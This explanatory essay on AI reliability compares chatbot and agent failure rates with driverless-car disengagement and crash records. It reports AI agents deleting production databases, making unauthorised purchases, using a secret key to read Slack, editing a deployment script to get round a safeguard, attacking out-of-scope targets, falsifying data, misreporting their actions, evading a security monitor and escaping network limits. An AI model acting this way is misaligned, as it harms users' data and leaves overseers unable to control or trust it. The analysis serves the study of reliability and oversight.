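OpenAI also estimates how often a new model will break its content rules. It takes past ChatGPT conversations, removes the last answer from each and has the new model write a replacement, which another model grades. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) predicts that 8.6 of every 100,000 answers from GPT-5.6 Sol would violate the company's harassment policy. That is about four nines of reliability per answer, before counting any safeguards outside the model. When OpenAI tried the method on GPT-5.5, which was already in use, the estimates typically differed from the measured rates by a factor of 1.2, with larger errors for rarer violations. The sample excludes conversations that aren't purely text and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve models.

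The corresponding estimate for GPT-5.5 was 56 per 100,000, and the one in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) was about 47. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is about one-sixth of GPT-5.5's, but OpenAI changed its method between the two. When it evaluated both models with the new method, their average violation rates were about the same.

Even four nines of reliability leaves many failures in a very popular service. If a billion people each have one conversation a week with a chatbot, they have about 143 million conversations a day. Even if only one conversation in a million goes badly wrong, there are about 143 bad conversations a day. To reduce that to one a day, the developer would need a failure rate of one in 143 million conversations, or slightly more than eight nines of reliability.

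### Deleted databases and an unwanted purchase

A chatbot's bad answer usually does harm only if somebody acts on it, whereas an agent can do harm directly. In July 2026, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 mistook a company's live database for a test copy and destroyed it. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that backups saved only part of the data.

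A similar incident in April is better documented. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms, was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the agent deleted the company's production database and its backups in nine seconds, with a single command to its cloud provider, Railway. Rental firms lost reservations, and some could find no record of customers who had come to collect a car.

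Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* describes an agent that ran into a problem with login credentials while working in a test environment. The agent found an access token that was meant for a limited purpose but carried broad permissions, and used it to delete a storage volume with one command. Railway's system did not ask for confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume. According to Techzine, some of the data could not be recovered, although Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* says the company got its data back two days later.

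This case combined a mistake with a breach of instructions. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reproduces the agent's later explanation, in which it said it had assumed without checking that the deletion would affect only the test environment. Its instructions also told it not to run destructive commands unless the user asked. A model's explanation of its actions is weak evidence of their cause, because the model may only be generating something plausible, but this one fits the sequence of events. A token limited to the test environment would have made the same mistake harmless to customers, with no change to the model.

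In two incidents in 2025, an agent took an action its user had not authorized. In February, the journalist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, to find cheap eggs. It bought a dozen for about $31, including delivery, without asking him. Operator had understood the errand well enough to complete a purchase, so it failed by pursuing the goal beyond what he had asked for. In July, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database for a project of the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no further changes. It then told him, wrongly, that the data could not be restored. The agent seems to have misjudged what its command would do, but running any such command broke his instruction.

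### Actions beyond what the user allowed

Several tests in 2026 measured how often agents exceed their permissions. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. It removed the last turn of each conversation and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce a new ending. A language model imitated the tools' responses, so the agents couldn't damage anything real. A language-model monitor then rated each ending for misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

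The monitor gave a rating of 3 or more to 34 of Astra's endings, or about one in 1,600, and to 73 of Sol's, or about one in 740. Neither model received a 4, the rating for actions that are part of a wider misaligned plan. By the rule of three, this shows only that the rate of 4s is below about one in 18,000 tasks.

In two of the flagged cases, the agent Astra exceeded its permission while pursuing its task. In one, a user asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret key from a running service and used the key to read Slack messages. In the other, a safeguard allowed new code to go live only from the main branch, and Astra edited the deployment script to permit an exception.

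In a similar test, GPT-5.5's rate of level 3 behaviour was one in 10,000. Astra's rate was six times as high, but the two aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI used different tasks and has since increased the kinds of misbehaviour it tracks from six to eleven. Some of the difference may still be real, since OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended.

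In another test, OpenAI placed agents in simulated workplaces with email, sales and project-management software. The test used ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions to provoke errors, so the error rates are far higher than they would be in normal use. OpenAI ran it with and without a written policy on when an agent must stop and ask for confirmation.

| Unwanted outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra with policy |
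|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Leak of private data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The written policy cut Sol's unauthorised transactions about fivefold. Switching from Sol to the newer Astra without the policy cut them by slightly more. With both changes, the rate fell to 4.3%, whereas independent improvements would have brought it down to about 1.3%. Astra and the policy evidently prevent many of the same failures, which is another example of correlated errors.

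Outside testers found higher rates under harsher conditions. In August 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs (8%) with safeguards off and internet access on. AISI later gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, for example by trying to slip malicious code into other people's open-source software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra did this in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%).

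The thirtyfold drop after a change of wording suggests that unclear limits caused much of the problem. But Astra often reasoned in writing about what was in scope before it went ahead, so in these attacks it was also pursuing a goal past its limits. It also often wrote that the environment might be simulated, and AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected its behaviour.

AISI also found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out such attacks, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI's tests mostly showed the opposite. Both results can be right, because a model may behave better than its predecessor in ordinary programming work and worse in unusual situations.

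Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found an even larger gap between models. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. But in 41% to 51% of Apollo's samples, depending on how long Astra was allowed to reason, its reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo therefore thinks the low rate of misbehaviour is not substantial evidence either way.

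*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced in late September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to Astra, in October. In internal tests, the model had gone beyond its authorised tasks, and had sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done or used outside tools when this was unsafe. The reported failures are again mostly cases of pursuing a goal too far.

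One improvement was that the model was less likely to give up before finishing a task. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI finds it difficult to balance this persistence against staying within scope. Training that rewards an agent for getting past obstacles can also teach it to get past those put there on purpose. None of these accounts gives a failure rate, so nobody can use them to compare GPT-6.1 with its predecessor.

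### How operators find rare failures

The simplest method is to read a random sample of conversations. This gives an unbiased estimate of how often common failures happen, but it rarely catches uncommon ones. Suppose staff at the service with a billion weekly users read 10,000 conversations a day. They would see a one-in-a-million failure about once every 100 days, and in that time it would happen roughly 14,000 times. They may also not recognise it, especially if it is a plausible falsehood on a subject they don't know.

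An automated monitor can read every conversation, but it also flags some harmless ones, and harmless conversations vastly outnumber failures. If a monitor catches 97.6% of the 143 daily failures but wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand, it produces about 140 true alarms and 143,000 false ones. Checking the false alarms at a minute each would take about 300 people working full time. Operators therefore raise the threshold for human review, which lets more real failures through.

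OpenAI tested its monitor for coding agents by running it ten times on each of 21 real transcripts that people had rated as severe. The monitor gave the right severity in 97.6% of these runs, but only 69% of the time on 63 borderline transcripts. OpenAI then removed the description of each kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, to see how well it would detect kinds that nobody had anticipated. The monitor still rated 95% of the severe cases at level 2 or higher, but fewer than half at level 3. Since staff mainly reviewed levels 3 and 4 at the time, most severe failures of a new kind might never have reached a person. OpenAI was developing further checks to bring unusual level 2 cases to people's attention.

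Monitors also depend partly on reading a model's written reasoning, which is becoming less informative. Astra tends to write less reasoning than Sol. When asked to follow a rule about its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, Astra succeeded 61% of the time and Sol 16%, for reasoning of about 1,000 tokens. When OpenAI told Astra to secretly sabotage OpenAI's systems, Astra sometimes avoided triggering the alert that summons the security team. A more sensitive monitor that could see all of Astra's reasoning and actions caught nearly every attempt, but OpenAI had set it up with little concern for false alarms.

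Detection may also come too late. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training that was supposed to be offline got past its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring raised an alarm after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. The PocketOS database was deleted in nine seconds, and preventing a failure like that requires a check before the action. In Codex, a second model reviews certain commands and can block them. In a test of what agents did after being refused, Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did.

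Another precaution is to release a model to a few users first. If the service gives a new model to 1% of its billion users for a week, they have about 10 million conversations with it. A one-in-a-million failure should then occur about ten times, which gives the operator a chance to find it before the other 99% are exposed. But a one-in-a-billion failure has only a 1% chance of appearing during that week, and after full release it would occur about once a week. The first users may also differ from the rest. OpenAI tried Astra on its own staff before the public, and warns that its results from internal programming work do not directly measure safety outside the company.

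Reports from users can reveal failures that no monitor was built to detect. The PocketOS incident, for example, became public because the company's founder posted an account online. But people report only what they notice. A wiped database is obvious within minutes, whereas an invented sentence in a medical note may go unnoticed for years, particularly if nobody kept the recording. Companies may also prefer to keep embarrassing failures quiet. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days. The definition focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it wouldn't normally cover a deleted company database. The law also doesn't require developers to report how many tasks their agents completed without an incident, which is needed to calculate a failure rate.

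## How driverless cars got from demonstrations to public service

Companies that deploy AI agents rarely publish both their failures and the number of tasks attempted. But for more than a decade, California required companies testing driverless cars on its roads to report how far the cars drove and how often a person took over. These reports, the companies' forecasts and the investigations of two serious crashes show how a learned system went from demonstrations to public service, and how much its engineers relied on things other than training.

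### Early demonstrations

In 2004 the American defence research agency DARPA offered a prize for a vehicle that could drive itself across 142 miles of the Mojave desert. The best entry covered about seven miles. Five vehicles finished a similar course a year later, and in 2007 six completed a course with traffic on a closed air base. Dmitri Dolgov, now co-chief executive of Waymo, recalls in an interview with the investment firm a16z that several veterans of these contests started Google's self-driving project. The project began in 2009 and became Waymo in 2016.

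The project's first goal was to drive ten 100-mile routes in California without the driver taking over, and the team reached it within two years. This was impressive engineering but weak evidence of reliability, because the team could repeat a route until the car succeeded. A car that needs help once every 100 miles on average will finish a 100-mile route 37% of the time, so it will need an average of about 27 attempts to complete all ten.

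A single ride shows even less about reliability. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a 2025 interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that one of Google's cars drove him around Palo Alto without a mistake in about 2014. He thought then that the technology was nearly ready. By Google's figures, its test drivers took over about once every 1,200 miles in 2015. At that rate, 98% of 20-mile rides would need no takeover, but a service giving 100,000 such rides a week would need about 1,600.

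### How the forecasts came out

Crooked Timber's *Getting it wrong on self-driving vehicles* (2021) attributes its author's mistaken forecast partly to the desert races. The author took them as a sign that computing had finally transformed transport, but the entrants had solved only the easiest part of the problem. The author also admits to wishful thinking, as somebody who was getting older and had never much liked driving.

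Companies were optimistic too. Google aimed to release its cars to the public by 2020, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Google's self-driving cars still need humans, says company report*. Ford's target was 2021. In October 2016 Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, which did not happen. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2023) recounts in *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* that Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo, after spending $3.6 billion.

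Google met its date in a limited sense. In October 2020 Waymo began offering the public rides with nobody in the driver's seat in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. The service covered about 50 square miles of wide, sunny streets, and the company was selling rides rather than cars.

Paul Christiano, whose argument for worst-case training led to Redwood's experiment, lost about a dozen bets on self-driving cars. In early 2016 he bet at even odds that people could hail one in ten American cities by July 2023. Christiano (2023) writes in *Self-driving car bets* that he put the probability at 60% after only 10 to 20 hours of research. By his count, at most one city, Phoenix, clearly qualified in time, though commenters pointed to limited services in several others by Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car company.

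Christiano disputes the common view that everybody in the field was too optimistic. Most people he asked thought 50% was too high, and the three who worked on self-driving cars thought it was crazy. With hindsight he would have said 30 to 40%, and he thinks 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. His main lesson is that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is much larger than benchmark scores suggest.

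He doesn't conclude that reliability will delay other uses of AI as much. Driving is unusual even for people, because most of it is easy and a driver's main job is to avoid mistakes in the rare moments that matter. A programmer can test and rethink code before releasing it. This distinction is fair for code that somebody checks, but less so for an agent that can delete a live database with one command.

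In the comments, Christiano guessed that ten of the fifty largest cities would have a service in about two and a half years, or early 2026. By the end of 2025, the public could hail a Waymo in parts of Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* records that in November 2025 California allowed the company to expand to areas including San Diego and Sacramento.

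### The disengagement reports

A disengagement happens when a safety driver takes over during testing or the system hands back control. The table shows figures from the California reports for Google's project, which later became Waymo. Each reporting year ends in November, and the first was two months longer than the rest.

| Reporting year | Test miles in California | Miles per disengagement | Nines gained since 2015 |
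|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 424,331 | 1,244 | – |
| 2016 | 635,868 | 5,128 | 0.6 |
| 2017 | 352,000 | 5,595 | 0.7 |
| 2018 | 1.2 million | 11,017 | 0.9 |
| 2019 | 1.4 million | 13,219 | 1.0 |
| 2020 | 628,839 | 29,945 | 1.4 |
| 2021 | 2.3 million | about 8,000 | 0.8 |
| 2025 | 3.3 million | 19,234 | 1.2 |

The first two rows use the company's mileage and its counts of 341 and 124 disengagements, which the campaign group Consumer Watchdog also reports. Waymo (2019) published the next two rates, and *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) lists those for 2019 and 2020. The disengagement rate fell by a factor of 24 over these five years, a gain of about 1.4 nines in per-mile reliability.

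The exact size of the gain is uncertain because Waymo had only 21 disengagements in 2020. A car with a true average anywhere from about 20,000 to 48,000 miles per disengagement could plausibly have produced that count. The uncertainty is greater for smaller fleets. The Chinese company AutoX led the 2021 ranking with one disengagement in 50,100 miles, according to Choi's *California DMV Stats Reveal Autonomous Driving Safety Efforts*. A second disengagement would have halved its average miles per disengagement.

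The figures also depend on where the cars drive. Waymo's rate in 2021 was almost four times worse than a year earlier. An analyst quoted by Choi attributed this to more testing in San Francisco. Suppose a car goes 30,000 miles between takeovers in the suburbs and 6,000 in a city centre. If the share of city driving rises from 10% to 80%, the same car's average falls from about 21,000 miles to about 7,000.

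Disengagements are also hard to interpret. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) points out that companies report different things and disengagements differ in importance. A company that tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt will look worse than one that tells them to wait. For the first reporting period, Google simulated what would have happened if its drivers had not taken over, and found that the car would have hit something in only 13 of 341 cases. Even a real system failure can be harmless. In IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith asks whether Waymo's car could have dealt with such failures by pulling off the road.

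Finally, the reports leave out much of the driving that matters most. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) explains that companies need not report disengagements in commercial service. Once a car is good enough to carry the public in an area, its miles there can drop out of the count, so more of the remaining miles come from new and difficult places. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* gives figures showing that in 2025 the test cars of Amazon's Zoox went three times as far between disengagements as Waymo's, even though Waymo had by far the larger driverless service.

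The companies complained about the measure for years. Claims Journal (2020) reports that Waymo and Cruise rejected it, and that Cruise's Kyle Vogt called the idea that it indicates readiness "a myth". A year later, Crowe found Cruise advertising a tenfold improvement in it. California has now abandoned the measure because, according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, it "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must instead report other events, including system failures, hard braking and cars getting stuck.

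### Does every nine take the same work?

Karpathy told Patel that "every single nine is the same amount of work", and guessed that Tesla had gained two or three nines in his five years there. Vance made a similar claim in 2022. The Technium's *The March of Nines* calls the idea that each nine takes equal work workplace folklore, and mentions a gloomier view, in which each nine takes ten times as much work as the last.

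Waymo's record to 2020 can support either claim, depending on how one measures work. In calendar time, Waymo gained 1.4 nines in five years, or about one nine every three and a half years. Almost half the gain came in the first year, but progress didn't clearly slow further after that.

Each additional nine of reliability took many more miles of driving than the last. The fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in total when the series began and 10 million by the end of 2018, roughly an eightfold increase. Disengagements became about nine times rarer over the same period, so gaining a nine took nearly a tenfold increase in accumulated driving. As with training data, reliability can keep gaining nines at a steady pace only while the mileage grows exponentially.

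Neither measure includes engineers, money or simulated driving, and five years is too short to establish any law. Cruise's early record is even harder to fit to one. IEEE Spectrum reports that Cruise's rate fell from over 500 disengagements per 1,000 miles in June 2015 to under 3 in September 2016, a gain of more than two nines in fifteen months, but Cruise drove less than five miles in June 2015. Waymo's data after 2020 can't be used to test the claim at all, because the roads it drove on changed along with the car.

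The line can't be used to predict when driverless cars will match people, because it tracks disengagements, and most of those would not even have led to a collision. At 0.28 nines a year, Waymo would go from 30,000 miles per disengagement to 100 million in nearly 13 years, but the 100 million miles for human drivers is per death.

### The Uber crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, which was enough time to stop. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her previous positions, so it failed to predict that she would keep moving into the car's path. Uber had also not designed the software to account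 for pedestrians away from a crossing.

The software recognised an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before the impact. By then it was too late to stop, but braking hard could still have reduced the speed. Because the software raised too many false alarms, Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response, so the car began to slow only in the last 0.2 seconds.

Uber had also turned off Volvo's built-in emergency braking system so that it would not interfere with Uber's software. When Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the accident, the system avoided the collision in 17 of them. The last safeguard was the safety driver, who was watching a television programme on a phone. Uber had recently cut the crew of each car from two people to one.

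The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, including its weak risk assessment and supervision of drivers. The network's errors would have mattered much less if Uber had left the Volvo's automatic braking on or kept a second person in the car. Mackworth found in the 1940s that people are bad at watching for rare events, so a lone driver on a repetitive route was a weak replacement for those safeguards.

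Uber's car was also far less reliable than that of its main rival, Waymo. According to company documents obtained by *The New York Times*, Uber was struggling to reach 13 miles between interventions in Arizona, while Waymo was reporting about 5,600 in California. The companies probably defined interventions differently, but that could hardly explain a more than 400-fold gap.

### The Cruise crash

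Choi reports that Cruise's test cars averaged 41,700 miles per disengagement in 2021, about five times as far as Waymo's. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

The engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that the software had misclassified the impact as a collision with the side of the car. The car was programmed to pull over after that kind of collision to avoid blocking traffic. The first impact would have been hard to avoid, but this safeguard caused the dragging. According to Exponent, an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and checked before driving on.

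The day after the crash, Cruise staff tried to show regulators a video that included the dragging, but a poor internet connection interrupted it and nobody described the missing part. A law firm that Cruise hired blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. NBC Bay Area lists a $112,500 penalty for withholding information, and Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators. General Motors abandoned the robotaxi business in December 2024. *Waymo claims its AVs are statistically safer than people* (Girling, 2025) suggests that the crash also made the rest of the industry more cautious.

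No one could have predicted either part of this failure from disengagement figures. The test record contained no evidence about what the company would tell a regulator, and it contained little about what the car would do after the first impact, because a safety driver would normally have taken over at that point.

### What makes the service reliable

Waymo uses several kinds of sensor because they fail in different conditions. Cameras can read signs and detect the colour of a traffic light, but low sun can blind them. Lidar measures distances with laser pulses and works in the dark. Radar measures speed directly and copes better with fog and rain. The latest Waymo design has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars. Combining sensors adds reliability only to the extent that their errors are independent, and the software may still misinterpret something like a cardboard box blowing across the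 road, even if the sensors locate it accurately.

The company also surveys streets before it offers a service there. The resulting map shows lanes, kerbs and traffic lights, so the car only has to detect what has changed. If the map shows a traffic light that the cameras can't find, the car can slow down instead of assuming that there isn't one. Maps go out of date, though, often because of roadworks.

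A driverless car can most easily avoid a difficult situation by not driving where it occurs. The car's operating domain is the set of places, roads, speeds and weather in which it may drive. Waymo started in the suburbs of Phoenix, then expanded to denser cities, and did not offer freeway rides to the public until November 2025. Restricting the domain is like letting the bank's model answer only routine letters, except that traffic can change after the journey has begun.

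Simulation lets engineers practise the situations that remain. By early 2019 Waymo had driven more than 7 billion simulated miles, about 700 for every real one. When a safety driver took over, engineers could recreate the scene and see what the car would have done alone. They could then change a cyclist's speed or the timing of a traffic light, so a fix for one strange event had to work on many versions of it.

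If the car still can't continue, it tries to stop somewhere safe, the driving equivalent of abstention. Engineers call this reaching a minimal risk condition. Stopping safely is much easier on a quiet street than on a freeway or a railway crossing, and pulling over can itself be dangerous, as it was in the Cruise crash.

### Remote assistance

A stopped or uncertain car can request help from a person. Waymo's remote assistants answer questions, such as whether a road is closed, and can suggest a path, but the car still does the steering and braking. They don't have time to prevent an imminent collision, and are mainly useful when the car has detected its own uncertainty.

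In February 2026 Waymo told Senator Edward Markey that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time, for a fleet of around 3,000 cars. If each assistant helps one car at a time and all the cars are on the road, the average car gets help at most 2.3% of the time. The limit is higher when fewer cars are out, and the true share could be far lower. The number of requests per mile would be a better measure of the cars' reliability, but it can't be worked out from staffing figures. In 2023 Vogt said Cruise's cars received remote assistance 2 to 4% of the time, and the company said that a session began every four or five miles.

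Karpathy told Patel that such services in some sense still rely on a person, who has been moved out of the car. That is partly right, but one person who occasionally advises 43 cars does a very different job from 43 drivers. According to The Technium, the cars would probably be less safe than human drivers without this help, though nobody knows.

Remote help is also least available when many cars need it at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights over a large area. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a stop sign, but they often sent a request for confirmation first. The remote team could easily handle requests that came independently, but the power cut triggered so many at once that answers came slowly and some cars blocked the streets.

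### Staged release

Waymo began running cars near Phoenix with no one at the wheel in late 2017 and took almost three years to open that service to everyone. It starts with more testing in each new city, because a good record in Phoenix is only partial evidence that the cars will drive reliably in San Francisco.

California now requires a similar sequence. Under the rules in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test for 50,000 miles with a safety driver, then another 50,000 without one, before it can apply to offer a commercial service. This mileage can't establish safety by itself. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a failure shows only that failures occur less than once in about 17,000 miles, while American drivers have a reported crash about once in 500,000 miles. The company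 must also submit a description of its safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle, software and operations are safe enough. If problems appear, the state can limit the fleet's size and speed, and where and in what weather it operates.

### From separate modules to large driving models

Engineers divided the software in early driverless cars into separate modules. One detected objects, another predicted their movements, a third planned a path and a fourth controlled the steering and brakes. Neural networks took over detection first, while engineers wrote much of the planning code by hand. Separate modules made the system easier to inspect, because a tester could find out whether a crash began with a missed pedestrian or a bad plan.

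But each module passes on only the information its designers chose. If the detector outputs only "pedestrian, stationary, two metres from the kerb", the planner gets no indication that the pedestrian is a child watching a ball roll into the road. Hand-written rules also multiply. A rule against crossing the centre line needs an exception for a parked lorry, and that exception needs its own exception for an oncoming cyclist.

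An end-to-end system trains one network, or several connected ones, to turn sensor data into a driving path. Training can then preserve whatever information helps with the final decision. The British company Wayve has used this approach since it was founded in 2017. Tesla adopted it in version 12 of its driver-assistance software, released widely in 2024. Musk said that version replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code.

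Waymo has moved in the same direction but kept some of its structure. Its current design, described in December 2025, uses a large "foundation model" that combines a fast network for processing camera, lidar and radar data with a slower vision-language model fine-tuned from Google's Gemini. General pretraining helps the slower model with things that driving data seldom contain, such as a vehicle on fire. Waymo trains large versions of these networks on its servers and then trains smaller ones to imitate them, because the car has to react in a fraction of a second using its onboard computers. Waymo's scaling study found that driving networks continue to improve with more data and computation.

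Limited computing power inside the car restricts how much reliability developers can gain by using larger neural networks. A commenter on Christiano's post estimated that Tesla's chip used about two thirds of 1% of the car's range. By that estimate, a computer using ten times the power would use over 6%, and one using a hundred times the power would use most of it.

### The case for cameras alone

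Tesla uses end-to-end learning with cameras as its only sensors. End-to-end learning can also be used with other sensors, though people often treat the two choices as one. Nissan's test cars with Wayve's software, shown in Tokyo in 2025, combined it with eleven cameras, five radars and a lidar.

The best argument for cameras is that people drive with their eyes. If human drivers go 100 million miles between deaths mostly by sight, camera images must contain nearly all the information a sufficiently good driver needs. Cameras are also cheap enough to put on every car, and a large fleet encounters more rare events. A million cars that each drive 30 miles a day will encounter a one-in-a-million-mile event about 30 times daily, while 3,000 cars driving 200 miles each will encounter it about once every two days. Engineers can then add those events to the training data if they can find them in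 the fleet's recordings. A system that needs no detailed map could also expand to a new city much faster.

Waymo's own research gives this approach some support. In 2024 its EMMA model, built on Gemini, planned routes from camera images and did very well on public planning tests. Waymo said the model was limited because it used no lidar or radar, took a lot of computation to run, and could process only a few frames at a time.

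People can drive by sight, but that doesn't show that present networks can do it reliably enough, and people also crash in glare and fog. In October 2024 American regulators began investigating Tesla's system after four crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. A lidar would measure distance without relying on the car to interpret an image correctly. Tesla began a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with a company employee in each car, and started giving some rides without one in January 2026. By then Waymo had been carrying the public without a driver for more than five years. Tesla's later start doesn't mean its method will fail, but the company has had much less time to show how it performs without supervision.

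### The checks that remain

A separate layer of software in Waymo's cars still verifies each path the network proposes before the car follows it. The cars also have a backup computer, backup steering and braking, and a separate system for avoiding collisions. Drago Anguelov, now head of Waymo's AI foundations team, explained this approach in a 2021 talk. He said the company combined learning with expert knowledge because handling cases with almost no training examples was still an open research problem.

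Such a check can be much simpler than the network it protects. Rejecting a path that passes through a detected pedestrian takes only geometry, whereas choosing a good path requires predicting what everyone nearby will do. But the check works only if the pedestrian is detected. If the same network supplies both the path and the list of obstacles, it may plan a path through an object it missed, and the check will approve that path. This is the strongest reason to keep a second kind of sensor that can trigger the brakes independently of the network.

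## The safety record of driverless cars and what it implies for language models

Waymo's cars have driven far enough with nobody at the wheel for researchers to compare their crashes with those of human drivers. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles this way in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table gives Waymo's figures, which count every crash regardless of who caused it, and converts each reduction in crashes into nines.

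| Kind of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Nines gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 0.75 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 0.74 |
| Airbag deployed in the driver's own vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% | 1.3 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 1.3 |

Human drivers on these streets have a crash that seriously injures or kills somebody about once in 4.7 million miles, or 6.7 nines per mile. Waymo's cars have one about once in 90 million miles, or almost eight nines. They are now safer than human drivers on these streets on every measure in the table, though in 2022 Vance thought driverless cars had a long way to go to match people.

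The serious-injury figure is less certain than it looks because it is based on so few crashes. The published percentages imply that Waymo had only three, where human drivers would have had about 58, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%, or between 0.8 and 2 nines. The figure for all injuries is much more certain because it is based on more crashes, about 180 for Waymo compared with about 1,020 for human drivers.

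In earlier releases, the reduction in serious-injury crashes was 92% after 170 million miles (Waymo) and 94% after 220 million (Waymo (2026)). Three such crashes in the first 170 million miles and none in the next 50 million would produce almost exactly these percentages. The reduction in all injury crashes was 82% in both releases.

### How the human benchmark is built

Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and official estimates of the miles people drive in the counties where its cars operate. They include only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways, where Waymo has driven too little for a comparison.

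They count the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. A driverless car that hits somebody else's car after 100 miles has done no worse than either of them, but it would look twice as bad if compared with a rate of one crash per 200 miles.

The researchers also adjust for where in each city the cars drive. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and one in the suburbs. If Waymo does 80% of its driving downtown, the right benchmark is five per million, even if most human driving takes place in the suburbs.

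The last adjustment is for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes aren't reported to the police, whereas federal rules require Waymo to report all of its own. The researchers therefore raise the injury-crash rate for human drivers by nearly half. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. They don't correct the rates for airbag or serious-injury crashes, so those comparisons may slightly understate Waymo's advantage. Waymo concedes that a national estimate of unreported crashes may not fit the cities where it operates.

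Waymo's reduction in injury crashes relative to human drivers varies between cities mainly because the human benchmark varies. Waymo's injury-crash rate is similar in San Francisco (0.67 per million miles) and Los Angeles (0.86), but the human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. The reduction is therefore 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles.

### The insurers' study

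The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. IIHS took 736 crash reports from all the driverless-car companies and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. It counted any crash in which an airbag deployed, for example, but not one in which somebody complained of pain and then left the scene. 22% of the reports qualified, including 64 about crashes of Waymo cars with no human driver.

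By this count Waymo crashed 68% less often per mile than people, a gain of about half a nine. It had 81% fewer injury crashes, which is very close to Waymo's own figure. The reduction in all crashes was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of people.

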